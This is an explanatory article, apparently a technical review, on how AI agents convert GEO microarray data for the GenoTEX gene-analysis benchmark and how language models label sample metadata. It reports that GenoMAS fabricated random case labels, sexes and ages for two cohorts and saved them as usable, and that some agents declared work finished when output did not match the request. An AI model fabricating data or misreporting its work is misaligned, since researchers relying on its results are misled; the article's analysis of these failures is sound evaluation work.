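Manus did attempt the conversion on another cohort, GSE77627, under the detailed prompt. Liu and colleagues report that it mishandled genes with several probes and did not transfer the converted values correctly to the final table.

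### How to convert probes to genes

The conversion starts with the annotation table in the SOFT file. For GSE117261, the bioinformaticians' code takes the gene names from the column gene_assignment. A shortened entry in this format, for the gene DDR1, looks like this:

```
NM_001954 // DDR1 // discoidin domain receptor tyrosine kinase 1 // 6p21.33 // 780
```

The annotation text contains an accession number for the RNA sequence, the gene symbol, the gene's full name, its position on the chromosome and NCBI's number for the gene. Only the gene symbol belongs in the final table. Under the GenoTEX guidelines, the analyst splits such text at separators, including commas, semicolons and double slashes. The later step that updates gene names drops the pieces that are not genes, such as the chromosome position "6p21.33".

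The right separator depends on the column. Splitting at double slashes works in gene_assignment, but it loses the second gene in a "Gene Symbol" entry such as "DDR1 /// MIR4640". An agent that reuses code written for one array on another can therefore lose genes without an error message.

Numeric identifiers like those in GSE117261 can also make gene lookups fail. pandas normally reads 7892501 in the expression table as a number. If the code loads the annotation table as text, the same identifier there is a string, and Python treats the two as different. Looking up the probes' genes in a Python dictionary then returns a missing value for every probe, again without an error.

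Once the identifiers match, the code makes one row for every pair of probe and gene. The toy study has three probes but four pairs, because 1007_s_at belongs to two genes:

| Probe | Gene | GSM01 | GSM02 | GSM03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1007_s_at | DDR1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 1007_s_at | MIR4640 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 207169_x_at | DDR1 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| 1053_at | RFC2 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

The code then groups the rows by gene and averages them. DDR1 has two rows, so its values become 7.9, 7.7 and 8.1. If the code renames the probes without averaging, the final table has two columns called DDR1, and later code that selects DDR1 gets both.

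Averaging is a convention, and other analysts use different methods. A worked example from Bioconductor, a large collection of R packages for genomics, keeps only the probe set with the widest interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values). For DDR1 in the toy study, this method would keep 1007_s_at and drop 207169_x_at. The resulting values, 8.1, 7.9 and 8.4, have a correlation of 0.99 with the averages, so an agent that chose this method would lose very little of its score for DDR1.

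### Outdated gene names

Even a correct annotation table can contain symbols that are no longer official, because GEO has arrays from many years and gene names change. Curators at SSPsyGene, an online resource on genes and psychiatric disorders, map several outdated symbols by hand because the official naming committee's alias table did not resolve them automatically. Examples include NOV (now CCN3), QARS (now QARS1) and TAZ (now TAFAZZIN).

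TAZ is especially difficult because biologists also use it as an informal name for another gene, WWTR1. A simple synonym dictionary can map TAZ to only one of the two genes, so Liu and colleagues needed precedence rules when they built theirs. If TAZ appears in a language model's training data mainly in papers about WWTR1, the model might well return the wrong gene.

Biomni omitted this step in the hypertension tests. It obtained gene symbols for GSE77627 but kept them as they appeared in the platform's annotation. Omitting the step has a moderate effect on the score. If an agent's table has exactly the right genes but 5% of the names are out of date, the table and the reference dataset share 95% of their gene names, and each has 5% that the other lacks. The Jaccard similarity of the gene columns is then 95/105, or about 90%.

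Outdated gene names can do more damage when an analysis combines two studies. If one table lists a gene as QARS and the other as QARS1, a program that looks for genes common to both will leave it out.

### A table that runs and scores almost zero

A table that still has its probe identifiers scores far lower. In the toy study, it would share the asthma, age and sex columns with the reference dataset but none of the three genes. Three of nine columns match, so Attribute Jaccard is 33%. With a real array, the agent's table might have 33,000 probes and the reference 18,530 genes, so only three of 51,533 columns match. Even if the agent gets all three clinical columns and every sample right, the linked table's CSC is about 0.006%.

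This can happen without the code failing. The file has the right number of patients and real measurements, and a regression runs on columns named 7892501 and 7892502 just as well as on columns named after genes. But it reports probe numbers, none of which match a gene in the reference list, so F1 is zero. The problem still counts as a success in the success rate, which depends only on whether the code ran and saved a result. The regression may also predict the disease in new patients as accurately as it would with gene names, because renaming the columns doesn't change the data.

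The mistake is more likely to cause a crash in problems that involve a second trait. When the method needs two studies, it looks for genes that appear in both tables and have a known link to the second trait. Probe numbers match none of the genes linked to that trait, so the code finds no columns to use. Any error message would come from the statistical step, long after the agent had finished preparing the data.

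This mistake is at least easy to repair. The measurements are intact, so someone who notices the probe numbers can still apply the annotation table to the saved file.

### Why agents make these mistakes

Liu and colleagues attribute the early failures to the specialized file format and to the lack of flexible feedback in MetaGPT and CodeAct. The format clearly contributed, since MetaGPT's code treats a series matrix file as an ordinary comma-separated table. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the systems still failed even with GenoAgent's library functions. GPT-4o could do some of the work in a different harness, GenoAgent, where it finished 14.35% of the benchmark's problems, although some of those may have needed only TCGA files.

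A lack of feedback explains MetaGPT's failures better than CodeAct's. Liu and colleagues describe CodeAct's approach as "static", but CodeAct is designed to let the model run code, read the output and revise its next step. It could have recovered from a loading error, yet it still did not produce working code.

A related explanation is that the agents wrote code before looking at the data. Printing the first ten lines of the toy file would have shown the exclamation marks, the begin marker and the header below it. Listing the files in the study's folder would have shown Cursor whether it had a SOFT file. Manus made the same kind of mistake with the clinical notes of GSE117261, where its code searched for a "clinical_group" field that is actually named "pah_subtype". The GenoTEX guidelines guard against this by having the analyst print the first few row identifiers and decide whether they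 are gene symbols.

An agent can inspect the data and still misread it if it doesn't use what it finds. Claude Code's script printed the column names, but its final version still kept the probe numbers.

Liu and colleagues also argue that agents lack the knowledge to plan the necessary steps. The AutoGen example fits this explanation well because its plan has no step for converting probes, but the better-documented cases fit less well. Claude Code omitted the conversion even when the detailed prompt described it, and Cursor's comment shows that the model could identify what the conversion required. The detailed prompt may have contributed because it allowed agents to skip steps. Running the same test with mandatory steps would show how much that mattered.

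For Claude Code and Cursor, the more likely problem is that nothing made the agent compare its finished table with the request. Both prompts asked for gene symbols, but the tables had numbers instead. The script ended normally, and the agent treated the job as done. Liu and colleagues similarly write that these agents have no mechanism to ensure that they follow a prescribed workflow.

Newer models seem to have overcome most of this. When Liu and colleagues later ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, on the whole benchmark, it averaged an F1 of 47.34%. It could not have scored that high if most of its tables still had probe numbers for column names.

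## Why is encoding the clinical trait harder than parsing the file?

Once an agent has a correct table of genes, it still has to work out which samples came from people with the disease. It can reuse a parser across studies, but it has to write new code for this step each time because laboratories describe their patients in their own words. An agent can misread these descriptions because it lacks the medical knowledge to understand them or because it writes its code without looking at them. The request may also leave open who counts as a patient, and sometimes the file does not contain the answer.

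The low scores for trait data do not show which of these caused them, but Liu and colleagues have published enough individual cases to give some idea. The cases also raise doubts about several of the reference labels.

### Finding breast cancer in a histology field

Liu and colleagues' training material for their bioinformaticians includes a study of tumors that had spread to the brain. According to the study's summary, 22 of the 44 tissue samples come from breast cancer and 22 from lung cancer. The sample characteristics cover age at diagnosis, sex, histology (the type of tumor tissue), smoking status and treatment. They have no field for the disease, and breast cancer does not appear in the printed values.

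The answer is in the histology field, with values such as "TNBC", "ER+ PR+ HER2-" and "adenocarcinoma". ER and PR are receptors for the hormones estrogen and progesterone, and HER2 is a receptor for growth signals. Doctors routinely test breast tumors for all three receptors, and a tumor that lacks them all is called triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC). The bioinformaticians' function therefore returns 1 if the value contains "TNBC", "ER+", "PR+" or "HER2+".

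The function returns 0 for "adenocarcinoma", which is harder to work out because a dictionary of medical terms would not be enough. An adenocarcinoma is a cancer that starts in gland tissue, and most breast cancers are adenocarcinomas too. The word identifies lung tumors here only because the summary describes them as lung adenocarcinoma, while the breast tumors have receptor labels.

The function returns no value for samples whose histology is "Unknown", so they are dropped under the guidelines. Liu and colleagues report that the function found 22 breast cancer samples, the same number as in the summary. If both numbers are right, the unknown samples must be lung tumors, and the bioinformaticians could have coded them as 0 by elimination.

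Better encoding also can't make up for a lack of healthy controls. Everyone in this study has cancer, so a 0 means lung cancer. A regression on these labels will find genes that differ between breast and lung tumors, but many of those genes probably also differ between healthy breast and healthy lung. GenoMAS accepted a more extreme case, GSE77790, in which two samples of esophageal cancer cells were the cases and 30 samples of other cancer cells were the controls.

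### Searching for words that are not there

The agents' attempts at this kind of encoding failed more simply. Liu and colleagues print a function from MetaGPT that trims spaces from the ends of the value and converts it to lowercase, which a comment in the code describes as "a placeholder for the actual conversion logic". GenoAgent's function does try to classify the tumor, returning 1 if the value contains "breast cancer", 0 if it contains "lung adenocarcinoma", and otherwise nothing.

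Applied to the histology field, the three functions give these results:

| Histology | Bioinformaticians | MetaGPT | GenoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNBC | 1 | "histology: tnbc" | no value |
| ER-PR- HER2+ | 1 | "histology: er-pr- her2+" | no value |
| adenocarcinoma | 0 | "histology: adenocarcinoma" | no value |
| Unknown | no value | "histology: unknown" | no value |

GenoAgent's search terms come from the study's summary. They describe the cohort correctly, but the submitters used different words for the individual samples. Even the lung tumors get no value, because their field contains "adenocarcinoma" rather than "lung adenocarcinoma".

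CodeAct did much the same with a study of epilepsy. Its function returns 1 for "TLE+HS", 0 for "control", and nothing for any other value. TLE+HS is the summary's abbreviation for temporal lobe epilepsy with hippocampal sclerosis (scarring in the hippocampus). The samples have labels such as "tissue: Hippocampus", so none matches. The function also compares the whole cell, including the key and the colon, so it would have missed "disease: TLE+HS" too. (Liu and colleagues' caption describes this as a breast cancer example, but the labels belong to the epilepsy study.)

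GenoAgent's model probably had the medical knowledge needed to write this function correctly. In another run of the same system, the reviewing agent rejected this code and recommended looking for breast cancer subtypes in the histology field. The model could make the connection, but not reliably. Printing the distinct values and running the function on each would have exposed the mistake in seconds. The mistake would also have been hard to miss later, because the final table would have been empty.

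### A cohort with its labels in another field

The sample characteristics are sometimes not enough to encode the trait. An example is GSE256539, one of the three hypertension cohorts on which Liu and colleagues tested six agents. Its source study, *Digital Spatial Profiling Identifies Distinct Molecular Signatures of Vascular Lesions* (2024), compared diseased blood vessels in idiopathic pulmonary arterial hypertension (IPAH) with arteries from control lungs. IPAH is high pressure in the lung arteries with no known cause.

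The dependable disease labels are in two lines of the file, the source name and the sample title, where the submitters wrote "IPAH Lung" or "Control Lung". The bioinformaticians' function searches both lines for "ipah" or "control". The sample characteristics also include IDs such as "individual: AH014" and "individual: UC003", but Liu and colleagues warn that these do not reliably show who has the disease. They do not explain the letters, and AH and UC could just as well stand for the hospitals that supplied the lungs as for patients and controls.

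Given the detailed prompt, Cursor instead wrote a general-purpose function. It returns 0 if a value contains "control", "normal", "healthy" or "negative", and 1 if it contains "case", "disease", "cancer", "tumor", "positive" or "affected". If nothing matches, it tries to read the value as a number. The code applies this function to individual IDs such as "AH014", which contain no keyword and are not numbers, so those samples get no value.

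Applying the function to the right field would not have fixed the problem. "Control Lung" would become 0, but "IPAH Lung" contains none of the keywords for disease, so every patient would still have no value. Following the guidelines would then remove the patients and leave a table of controls.

The keyword lists would cause worse errors in other studies because the wrong values they produce look valid. The function checks for control words first, so "triple-negative breast cancer" matches "negative" and becomes 0. "Unaffected" contains "affected" and becomes 1.

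Cursor's instructions may be partly to blame. Under the GenoTEX guidelines, as Liu and colleagues print them, the analyst looks for the trait in the sample characteristics. An agent that followed them exactly would never see the source name or title. But Cursor received the later GenoMAS instructions. The simplified version in the GenoMAS paper mentions only "phenotype data", so we can't tell whether the full instructions pointed to the right lines.

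Another problem is that several samples come from the same person, as the word "individual" in the IDs suggests. The researchers sampled about 12 small regions from each of 11 IPAH lungs and 5 control lungs. GenoTEX only accepts GEO studies with at least 30 samples, and this study has only 16 people, so the samples in this cohort must be regions of tissue. A table with one row per sample has close to 200 rows, which an ordinary regression would treat as independent. Although the individual IDs don't help identify the disease, an analyst needs them to group rows from the same person.

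Manus had a related problem with GSE117261, another of the three cohorts. Liu and colleagues wrote in the 2025 version of their paper that the "clinical_group" field in Manus's code did not exist, but they corrected this in the October 2026 version, noting that the cohort has both a clinical group and a disease subtype. Manus's code converts only two of the field's values to numbers: "all PAH", for pulmonary arterial hypertension, and "FD", which is probably short for "failed donor", a lung that surgeons could not use for a transplant. It leaves any other value as text, so the trait column could contain both numbers and words.

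### Is a cirrhotic liver a case or a control?

GSE77627 has clearly labeled samples, and the agents read the labels correctly. They still disagreed with the reference about what to do with them.

The study is about portal hypertension, which is high pressure in the vein that carries blood from the intestines to the liver. The most common cause in Western countries is cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver. Some patients develop high pressure without cirrhosis and without any known cause, and their liver usually still works normally. Doctors call this idiopathic non-cirrhotic portal hypertension (INCPH). The cohort has 54 samples in three groups:

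- 14 histologically normal livers (HNL)
- 18 livers with INCPH
- 22 livers with cirrhosis (LC)

The bioinformaticians coded both diseased groups, INCPH and cirrhosis, as 1 and the normal livers as 0, which gives 40 cases and 14 controls. Liu and colleagues report that Biomni, Claude Code and Manus each produced a version that coded only INCPH as 1. This counts the cirrhosis samples as controls and gives 18 cases and 36 controls. Biomni also wrote a version that excludes the cirrhosis samples, and Claude Code wrote one that codes the three groups as 0, 1 and 2.

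To see how the benchmark would score the first version, we need the correlation between two columns of zeros and ones. The reference and the agent agree on 18 cases and 14 controls. For 22 samples the reference has 1 and the agent 0, and for no sample is it the other way round. The correlation is

(18 × 14 − 22 × 0) / √(40 × 14 × 18 × 36) = 252 / 602 = 0.42

The four numbers under the square root are the reference's cases and controls and the agent's cases and controls. According to Claude Code's comments, the cohort has no data on age or sex. If the agent gives the trait column the right name and adds no others, Attribute Jaccard is therefore 1, and the trait CSC depends only on the samples and the correlation:

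| How the agent treats cirrhosis | Samples kept | Correlation with reference | Trait CSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case, like the reference | 54 of 54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate class, coded 2 | 54 of 54 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Excluded | 32 of 54 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Control | 54 of 54 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

These scores do not measure the scientific merit of each choice. Excluding cirrhosis leaves a clean comparison of 18 INCPH livers with 14 normal ones, and every remaining label agrees with the reference. Liu and colleagues object that this discards 40% of the data, which is a fair concern about statistical power. The 0/1/2 coding scores much higher, but a regression would treat cirrhosis as the same condition as INCPH at twice the severity, and nothing in the study supports that.

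The order changes again in the linked table, which has thousands of gene columns. Labeling the cirrhosis samples as controls leaves the score close to 100%, while excluding them limits it to 59%.

The original study's design explains the 18/36 split better than a failure to understand disease biology, the explanation Liu and colleagues gave in their 2025 version. The researchers who collected the samples reported 292 genes whose expression differed between INCPH and a control group of cirrhotic and normal livers. They wanted to find out what is distinctive about INCPH, so a comparison with cirrhosis made sense. An agent that takes its labels from this design will arrive at 18 cases and 36 controls.

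The reference would make sense if the question were which genes differ between people with any kind of portal hypertension and people without it. Liu and colleagues defend this choice by noting that cirrhosis accounts for about 90% of portal hypertension cases in Western countries. But the labels depend on how many people with cirrhosis have portal hypertension, which can't be worked out from that statistic alone. Suppose 100 people in a town have portal hypertension and 90 of them have cirrhosis. If the town has 150 people with cirrhosis, 60 of them do not have portal hypertension.

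Portal hypertension is common in people with cirrhosis, especially advanced cirrhosis, so the reference may well be right about most or all of the 22 patients. But the label "LC" records liver scarring, not pressure in the portal vein. Confirming the reference labels would require, for each patient, a pressure measurement or a clear sign of high pressure, such as swollen veins in the esophagus.

Combining the groups also affects which genes the regression finds. Of the 40 cases, 22 have cirrhosis, which drastically changes liver tissue. Many of the genes that separate cases from controls will probably reflect scarring, even though the other 18 cases don't have cirrhosis.

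In the October 2026 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues more cautiously describe the agents' labels as inconsistent with the "benchmark phenotype definition", meaning the benchmark's own rule for who counts as a case. This is accurate, but it also makes the disagreement partly a matter of convention, and an agent can't follow a convention it hasn't been told about.

### Which kind of hypertension?

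The general prompt, as Liu and colleagues print it, never names or defines the trait. It requires a column for "the trait", with the trait's name as the heading. They made small changes to the prompt for each agent and may have added the name then, but the agents' code suggests they didn't. Biomni called its column "INCPH" and Claude Code used "trait", although the benchmark's name is "Hypertension". An agent that has to guess the trait from a study of INCPH would reasonably choose INCPH.

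A column named "INCPH" would get a trait CSC of zero regardless of its values, since no column name would match the reference.

Telling the agents that the trait was "Hypertension" would also have raised the question of whether to include portal hypertension and pulmonary arterial hypertension. Without a qualifier, the word normally means high blood pressure in the arteries that supply the whole body, which is measured with a cuff on the arm. The other two conditions affect different blood vessels and have different causes, and a person can have either one with a normal arm reading.

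Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues use "hypertension" in its ordinary sense. In the GenoTEX paper, they pair hypertension with all other traits because it is so widespread, which is true of ordinary high blood pressure but not of IPAH. They check the plausibility of GenoMAS's genes for hypertension by looking for links to blood pressure. The notes they print from GenoMAS's runs also list GSE117261 under "Pulmonary arterial hypertension". This suggests that the benchmark has a separate trait for that disease, even though the six-agent test used the same cohort for "Hypertension".

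If "hypertension" has its ordinary meaning, none of the three test cohorts contains the trait. It should then be marked as unavailable, and both the agents' labels and the reference are wrong. A broader reading that includes high pressure in any blood vessel is defensible, but a list of "hypertension genes" might then come from the liver, the lungs or the blood, depending on which study was the largest.

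The GEO records describe what the researchers measured, so they can't show whether the benchmark's hypertension trait was meant to include portal hypertension. One sentence in the prompt would have settled this, either by limiting the trait to high blood pressure in the systemic arteries or by telling the agent to count portal hypertension from any cause.

The definition also affects many other problems, because the method may need a hypertension study to estimate who has hypertension in a study of another trait. If it uses GSE77627 for an asthma problem, the analysis adjusts for predicted liver disease. The guidelines also favor studies with more samples, regardless of how many people the samples came from. A study like GSE256539, with a dozen samples per lung, is therefore more likely to be selected than a study of 16 people should be.

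### How much is missing medical knowledge?

In the cases with published code, the models usually seem to have had the medical knowledge they needed to encode the trait, although the GenoTEX paper concludes that even the most advanced language models often make mistakes in specialized fields. Encoding does require such knowledge, since a model that has never come across "TNBC" will not find the breast cancer patients.

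Claude Code's comments on GSE77627 spell out all three abbreviations, and its expansion of INCPH contains the words "portal hypertension". It describes cirrhosis as "another condition", which is correct if the trait is INCPH and wrong if it is portal hypertension. We therefore can't tell from the code whether the model knew that cirrhosis can cause portal hypertension. We could find out by asking it directly or by repeating the test with a definition in the prompt.

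Better evidence comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues removed GenoAgent's Domain Expert, the agent that answers its medical questions. The CSC for trait data fell from 32.28% to 4.68%. All of GenoAgent's agents run on the same language model, so the Domain Expert has no medical knowledge that the others lack. It does have a narrower task, because it receives the study's metadata, a summary of the values and a question about them, without most of the programming history. The large drop suggests that the model often has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it while writing code.

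GenoMAS points in the same direction. Its Domain Expert is a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Liu and colleagues chose for its broad scientific knowledge. Yet the score for trait data is only a third of a point higher than GenoAgent's. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, a more knowledgeable model should have helped more. (It is possible that the model did read the notes better and that the score failed to register it, since mismatched columns and disputable reference labels also limit the score.)

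### A training example that may mislabel the controls

The epilepsy study that CodeAct got wrong also appears as an example in the bioinformaticians' training material. According to its summary, the researchers collected brain tissue from six patients with epilepsy and nine controls. The controls were people who needed surgery after a head injury, and their samples came from normal temporal or parietal cortex, two regions of the brain's outer layer.

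The sample characteristics include sex, age and tissue type, but not diagnosis. The tissue is "Hippocampus", "Temporal lobe" or "Parietal lobe". Liu and colleagues' example code returns 1, for epilepsy, if the tissue is hippocampus or temporal lobe, and 0 if it is parietal lobe.

This rule appears to contradict the summary. The code labels any control whose tissue came from the temporal lobe as having epilepsy. The mistake is easy to make because the patients have *temporal lobe* epilepsy, and the name seems to match the tissue. If five of the nine controls gave temporal lobe tissue, for example, the code would report 11 cases, five of them people with a head injury.

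Liu and colleagues write that they ran the function and found exactly six positive samples, as the summary suggests. But six positives are only possible if none of the controls came from the temporal lobe. If none did, the rule works for this file, and the summary's phrase "temporal or parietal" is misleading. If any did, either the reported check or the printed code is wrong. Counting the samples of each tissue type would show whether the rule works. If there are six hippocampus samples and at least one from the temporal lobe, the rule is wrong.

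This study has another weakness that relabeling cannot fix. If the six patients' samples all come from the hippocampus and the controls' samples all come from the cortex, a regression cannot separate the effects of epilepsy on gene expression from the differences between the two brain regions.

Liu and colleagues published only a handful of reference encodings, so we can't estimate how many of the others have similar problems. But they chose these examples to show how the work should be done. If trained people produce debatable labels even here, those labels probably account for some of the disagreement between the agents and the reference.

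### When the file has no answer

For many cohorts, the correct output is no trait column. Liu and colleagues read through GenoMAS's runs and found several in which the system produced a trait column anyway.

GSE71994 has blood samples from 20 people with ordinary high blood pressure, each sampled twice. All were taking medication, and the study compared patients whose blood pressure was under control with those whose was not. GenoMAS coded readings of 140 mmHg or more as 1 and lower readings as 0, which gave 16 positive and 24 negative samples. This threshold is commonly used to diagnose hypertension, but the cohort has no healthy controls, so a 0 here means that the medication is working. GenoMAS correctly described the two groups as controlled and uncontrolled patients in its own note, but still saved the table as usable.

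For a request about Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a rare and fatal brain disease, GenoMAS used GSE87629, a study in which every participant has celiac disease. The study's only numerical clinical measurement describes damage to the lining of the intestine. GenoMAS used it as the label for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, although a comment in its code correctly explains that lower values mean more severe celiac disease. The code seems to rest on the assumption that a cohort assigned to a trait must contain that trait.

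GSE44147 led to a similar mistake with the trait "Longevity". This part of the study contains brain samples from mice aged 2 to 904 days, so it does not belong in a benchmark of human data. GenoMAS coded mice older than 365 days as long-lived, but the file records each mouse's age when the researchers collected the tissue, not how long it would have lived. The age column came from the same field, so the trait was a cruder version of age, and accounting for age would have left almost nothing to explain.

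GenoMAS can mark a trait as unavailable instead of guessing. It did this for the trait "Stroke" in GSE125771, a study of fatty deposits in the neck arteries. Such deposits can cause strokes, but the file does not record which patients had one, so GenoMAS stopped.

In the worst cases, GenoMAS made up the labels. In GSE90074, a study for the trait atherosclerosis, the only sample characteristic it found was "pool of human cell line RNA". That sounds like the reference material that some laboratories put in the second channel of a two-color microarray. If so, the patients' details may have been under the other channel. GenoMAS's code picked 40% of the samples at random as cases and gave every sample a random sex and a random age between 40 and 80.

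The resulting table has real gene measurements and a plausible mix of cases and controls, so it passed the system's check on the distribution of the trait, and GenoMAS saved it as usable. Any association a regression finds between genes and these labels is due to chance. Liu and colleagues found invented labels in only one other cohort, GSE87005. In both cases, the agent wrote in its notes that it had generated synthetic clinical data "for testing purposes only".

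## How well do language models read sample descriptions when that is their only job?

A coding agent that encodes a trait has to find the relevant notes, understand them and write a function that works for every sample in the study. Several research groups have built systems that only read descriptions and return labels, such as "liver" and "cirrhosis". The best results from these systems are far above the trait scores in GenoTEX, but accuracy varies a lot with how exact the label has to be.

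### Labeling 800,000 GEO samples

Szczepaniak and Wren (2026), in *Context-aware LLM extraction and controlled-vocabulary normalization of GEO transcriptomic sample metadata*, ran a language model on 804,427 human GEO samples. Their pipeline gives each sample a label for tissue, condition and treatment, in three steps:

1. Extraction. The model reads the notes for one sample and fills in the labels it can find.
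2. Inference from the study. If a label is missing, the pipeline infers it from the description of the whole study and from the labels of sibling samples, meaning the other samples in that study.
3. Linking. The pipeline matches each label to a controlled vocabulary, a list of approved terms with identifiers. It uses Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a general medical vocabulary, and Cellosaurus, a catalog of cell lines. It groups similar labels that are in neither.

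In the toy asthma study, the notes for GSM02 contain only "group: HV". The study's title mentions airway biopsies and its summary defines HV as healthy volunteers, so the second step could supply both the tissue and the condition. Sibling samples are probably a better guide to tissue than to disease. If 29 of a study's 30 samples come from the airway, the last one probably does too. But a study that compares patients with controls includes both by design, so an unlabeled sample could be either.

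On a manually curated benchmark, the pipeline labeled tissue with 99.67% accuracy and condition with 95.0%. These percentages match 299 and 285 correct answers out of 300, so the benchmark may have had about 300 samples or a multiple of that. With 300 samples, the 95% confidence interval for condition accuracy would run from about 92% to 97%. How the curators worked also matters, because people who check a model's suggestions are more likely to accept a debatable label than people who write their own.

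The linking step was accurate but left many labels without an identifier. When the vocabulary contained a correct entry for a condition, the pipeline linked it correctly 99.3% of the time. But it assigned an identifier to only 62.91% of all condition labels and 23.13% of treatment labels. Exact matching against MeSH reached only 35.01% and 7.46%. A search of the results by identifier will therefore miss many samples, even if their text labels are correct. An agent that cleans a single study doesn't need the identifiers, but they would help it find other studies of the same disease.

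### When the label has to be exact

Rogic and colleagues, who curate the Gemma database, tested GPT-4o on two narrower tasks, identifying the mouse strains and the cell lines used in an experiment. The model received the GEO metadata and, where available, the title, abstract and methods of the published article. It had to answer with terms from an ontology, a controlled vocabulary that arranges terms from general to specific. GPT-4o correctly annotated mouse strains in 77% of 6,013 experiments and cell lines in 59% of 3,377 experiments.

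GPT-4o faced a stricter test than Szczepaniak and Wren's model, so its lower scores don't show that it reads less well. GPT-4o had to find every strain or cell line in an experiment and add no others. It also had to distinguish close relatives, such as C57BL/6 and its substrain C57BL/6J, and ignore strains that the text mentioned but the experiment did not use.

The cell-line task was harder partly because the ontology had 46,032 terms, too many to fit in the prompt. GPT-4o listed the cell-line names it found, a search program retrieved the 50 most similar terms for each, and the model chose among them. In GSE41790, GPT-4o correctly found "BJ cells", but the search ranked the right term 87th, so it was not among the 50 and the model chose "BJ-derived cell line" instead. In GSE1977, GPT-4o wrongly identified "NoCa" as a cell line, although the submitters used it for patients with no cancer.

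Simpler methods did much worse on the strain task. BM25, a standard text-search method, returned "A/J" for 165 of 500 experiments and was right three times, apparently because it split the strain's name into two letters.

Newer language models did not help much. On random samples of 500 experiments, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was statistically indistinguishable from the best 2026 models that Rogic and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.6 made significantly fewer mistakes on strains after Rogic and colleagues added an instruction to choose the most general strain that fit the evidence, unless the text named a specific substrain. The models' earlier wrong answers had often been close to the right strain, but the instructions had not said how specific to be.

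In *Extraction of biological terms using large language models*, Ikeda, Zou and colleagues (2025) also studied cell lines, using sample descriptions from the international database BioSample. Their benchmark has 600 human samples from two types of experiment. Within each type, every sample comes from a different project. They started from labels that human curators had written for another database, and four experts checked the final answers.

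The openly available model Llama 3.1 70B read every field of each record and extracted the cell line's name. A matching program then looked up the name in Cellosaurus, and the model chose among the results if there were several. The baseline was MetaSRA, a rule-based program that accepts cell lines only from fields with names such as "cell line" and "cell type".

The model-assisted pipeline correctly identified 93.0% of the cell-line samples, compared with 72.1% for MetaSRA. When it named a cell line, it was right 92.3% of the time, about the same as MetaSRA's 90.3%. The language model's main advantage was therefore that it found information in unexpected places. Ikeda and colleagues found the common cell line HEK293T under 27 different field names, including "tissue", "strain" and "isolate". In the hypertension cohort GSE256539, the disease labels are likewise in the title and source name.

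The pipeline's most common error, in 12 of 41 cases, was to report a cell line when the sample was something derived from it. For instance, a record may correctly name a stem-cell line when the researchers measured nerve cells grown from it, which are a different kind of sample.

Ikeda and colleagues then asked the model which genes the experimenters had altered in each sample, and how. It got both the gene and the type of alteration right in 80.3% of the 579 answers they could score. They excluded samples for which their prompt did not define a single correct answer, such as those with fused genes, and did not count missed genes as errors. The 80.3% therefore measures only how often the answers the model gave were right on clear cases.

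### Mistakes in the records themselves

GPT-4o's labels were sometimes right when they differed from those of Gemma's human curators. Rogic and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and corrected Gemma's strain labels for 230 experiments and its cell-line labels for 17. The source material was inconsistent in at least 37% of these 247 cases. For example, GEO lists the mice in GSE135602 as FVB, while the article lists them as FVB/N. The record for GSE127190 gives C57BL/6J in the study design and C57BL/6 in the sample notes. Gemma probably contains more curation errors than these, because the reviewers did not check experiments on which the curators and the model agreed.

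Faulty records also caused errors. The submitters of GSE55188 wrote "C57/Bl6" instead of C57BL/6, and GPT-4o failed to return the strain. In GSE56690, a similar misplaced slash probably led it to answer C57BL. But irregular spelling cannot explain most of the errors. GPT-4o was wrong in 20.2% of the experiments where simple text matching had found the correct strains, compared with 25.6% of those where text matching had failed.

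Other errors came from the model. For GSE59018, GPT-4o reported FVB/NJ when the text mentioned only FVB. The quotation it gave as evidence had the correct name, so a curator could have spotted the mistake quickly. Rogic and colleagues checked the quotations from four models and found over 98% of them in the source text, ignoring differences in punctuation and spacing. They recommend that models propose labels with quotations and that human curators approve the labels.

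### Looking up the permitted terms

A language model may understand a description and still not know which term a database requires. Hardi, O'Connor and colleagues built an agent called ARMS that can look up the required term (*Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent*, 2026). They tested it on 839 old records from the Human BioMolecular Atlas Program (HuBMAP), a consortium mapping the human body at the level of single cells. An expert had already converted these records to the consortium's current standard.

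ARMS downloads a template that defines each field and its permitted values. If a field requires an ontology term, the agent searches BioPortal, an online collection of ontologies, and chooses from the results. The baseline was the same language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, with similar instructions but no lookup tools. Its prompt listed the fields and named the vocabularies, so the model had to recall the terms from its training.

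| Measure | Prompt only | ARMS |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all fields | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Recall, all fields | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Precision, ontology fields | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Recall, ontology fields | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Precision and recall here compare each system's values with the expert's. Repeated values inflate ARMS's recall, which is lower on unusual terms. When Hardi and colleagues gave each distinct value equal weight, ARMS's recall on the ontology fields fell to 0.67, compared with only 0.30 for the baseline.

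The two systems also made different kinds of mistakes. With repeated errors counted once, the baseline entered a different value in 491 of its 715 disagreements with the expert. ARMS left the field blank in 304 of its 461, as its instructions require when it finds no valid value. Many of these blanks are defensible, because 205 are in a single field where the expert kept old sample IDs that break the template's format. An agent that cleans GEO data needs a similar rule for leaving fields blank, since GenoMAS filled gaps in two cohorts with random patient labels.

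However, the method depends on having a template. HuBMAP's fields describe things like the sequencing instrument and the reagent kit, and the consortium has defined valid entries for them, but GEO has no template that defines who counts as a case of hypertension.

### Reusing labels that people have already made

Curators have already labeled the samples in some GEO studies, so nobody needs to read those descriptions again. *MetaHQ* (Hicks, Valtadoros and colleagues, 2026) combines annotations from 13 sources into one database and converts them to common vocabularies. The November 2026 version covers 567,412 samples from 27,128 studies, up from 188,223 samples in the February preprint. Gemma alone contributes 351,733 samples.

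MetaHQ covers about 7% of the samples in GEO, which also holds other kinds of data. Tissue and disease labels are common, but few samples also have both age and sex labels. So an agent could use MetaHQ to check its trait column for some studies but would still have to read the original notes for most.

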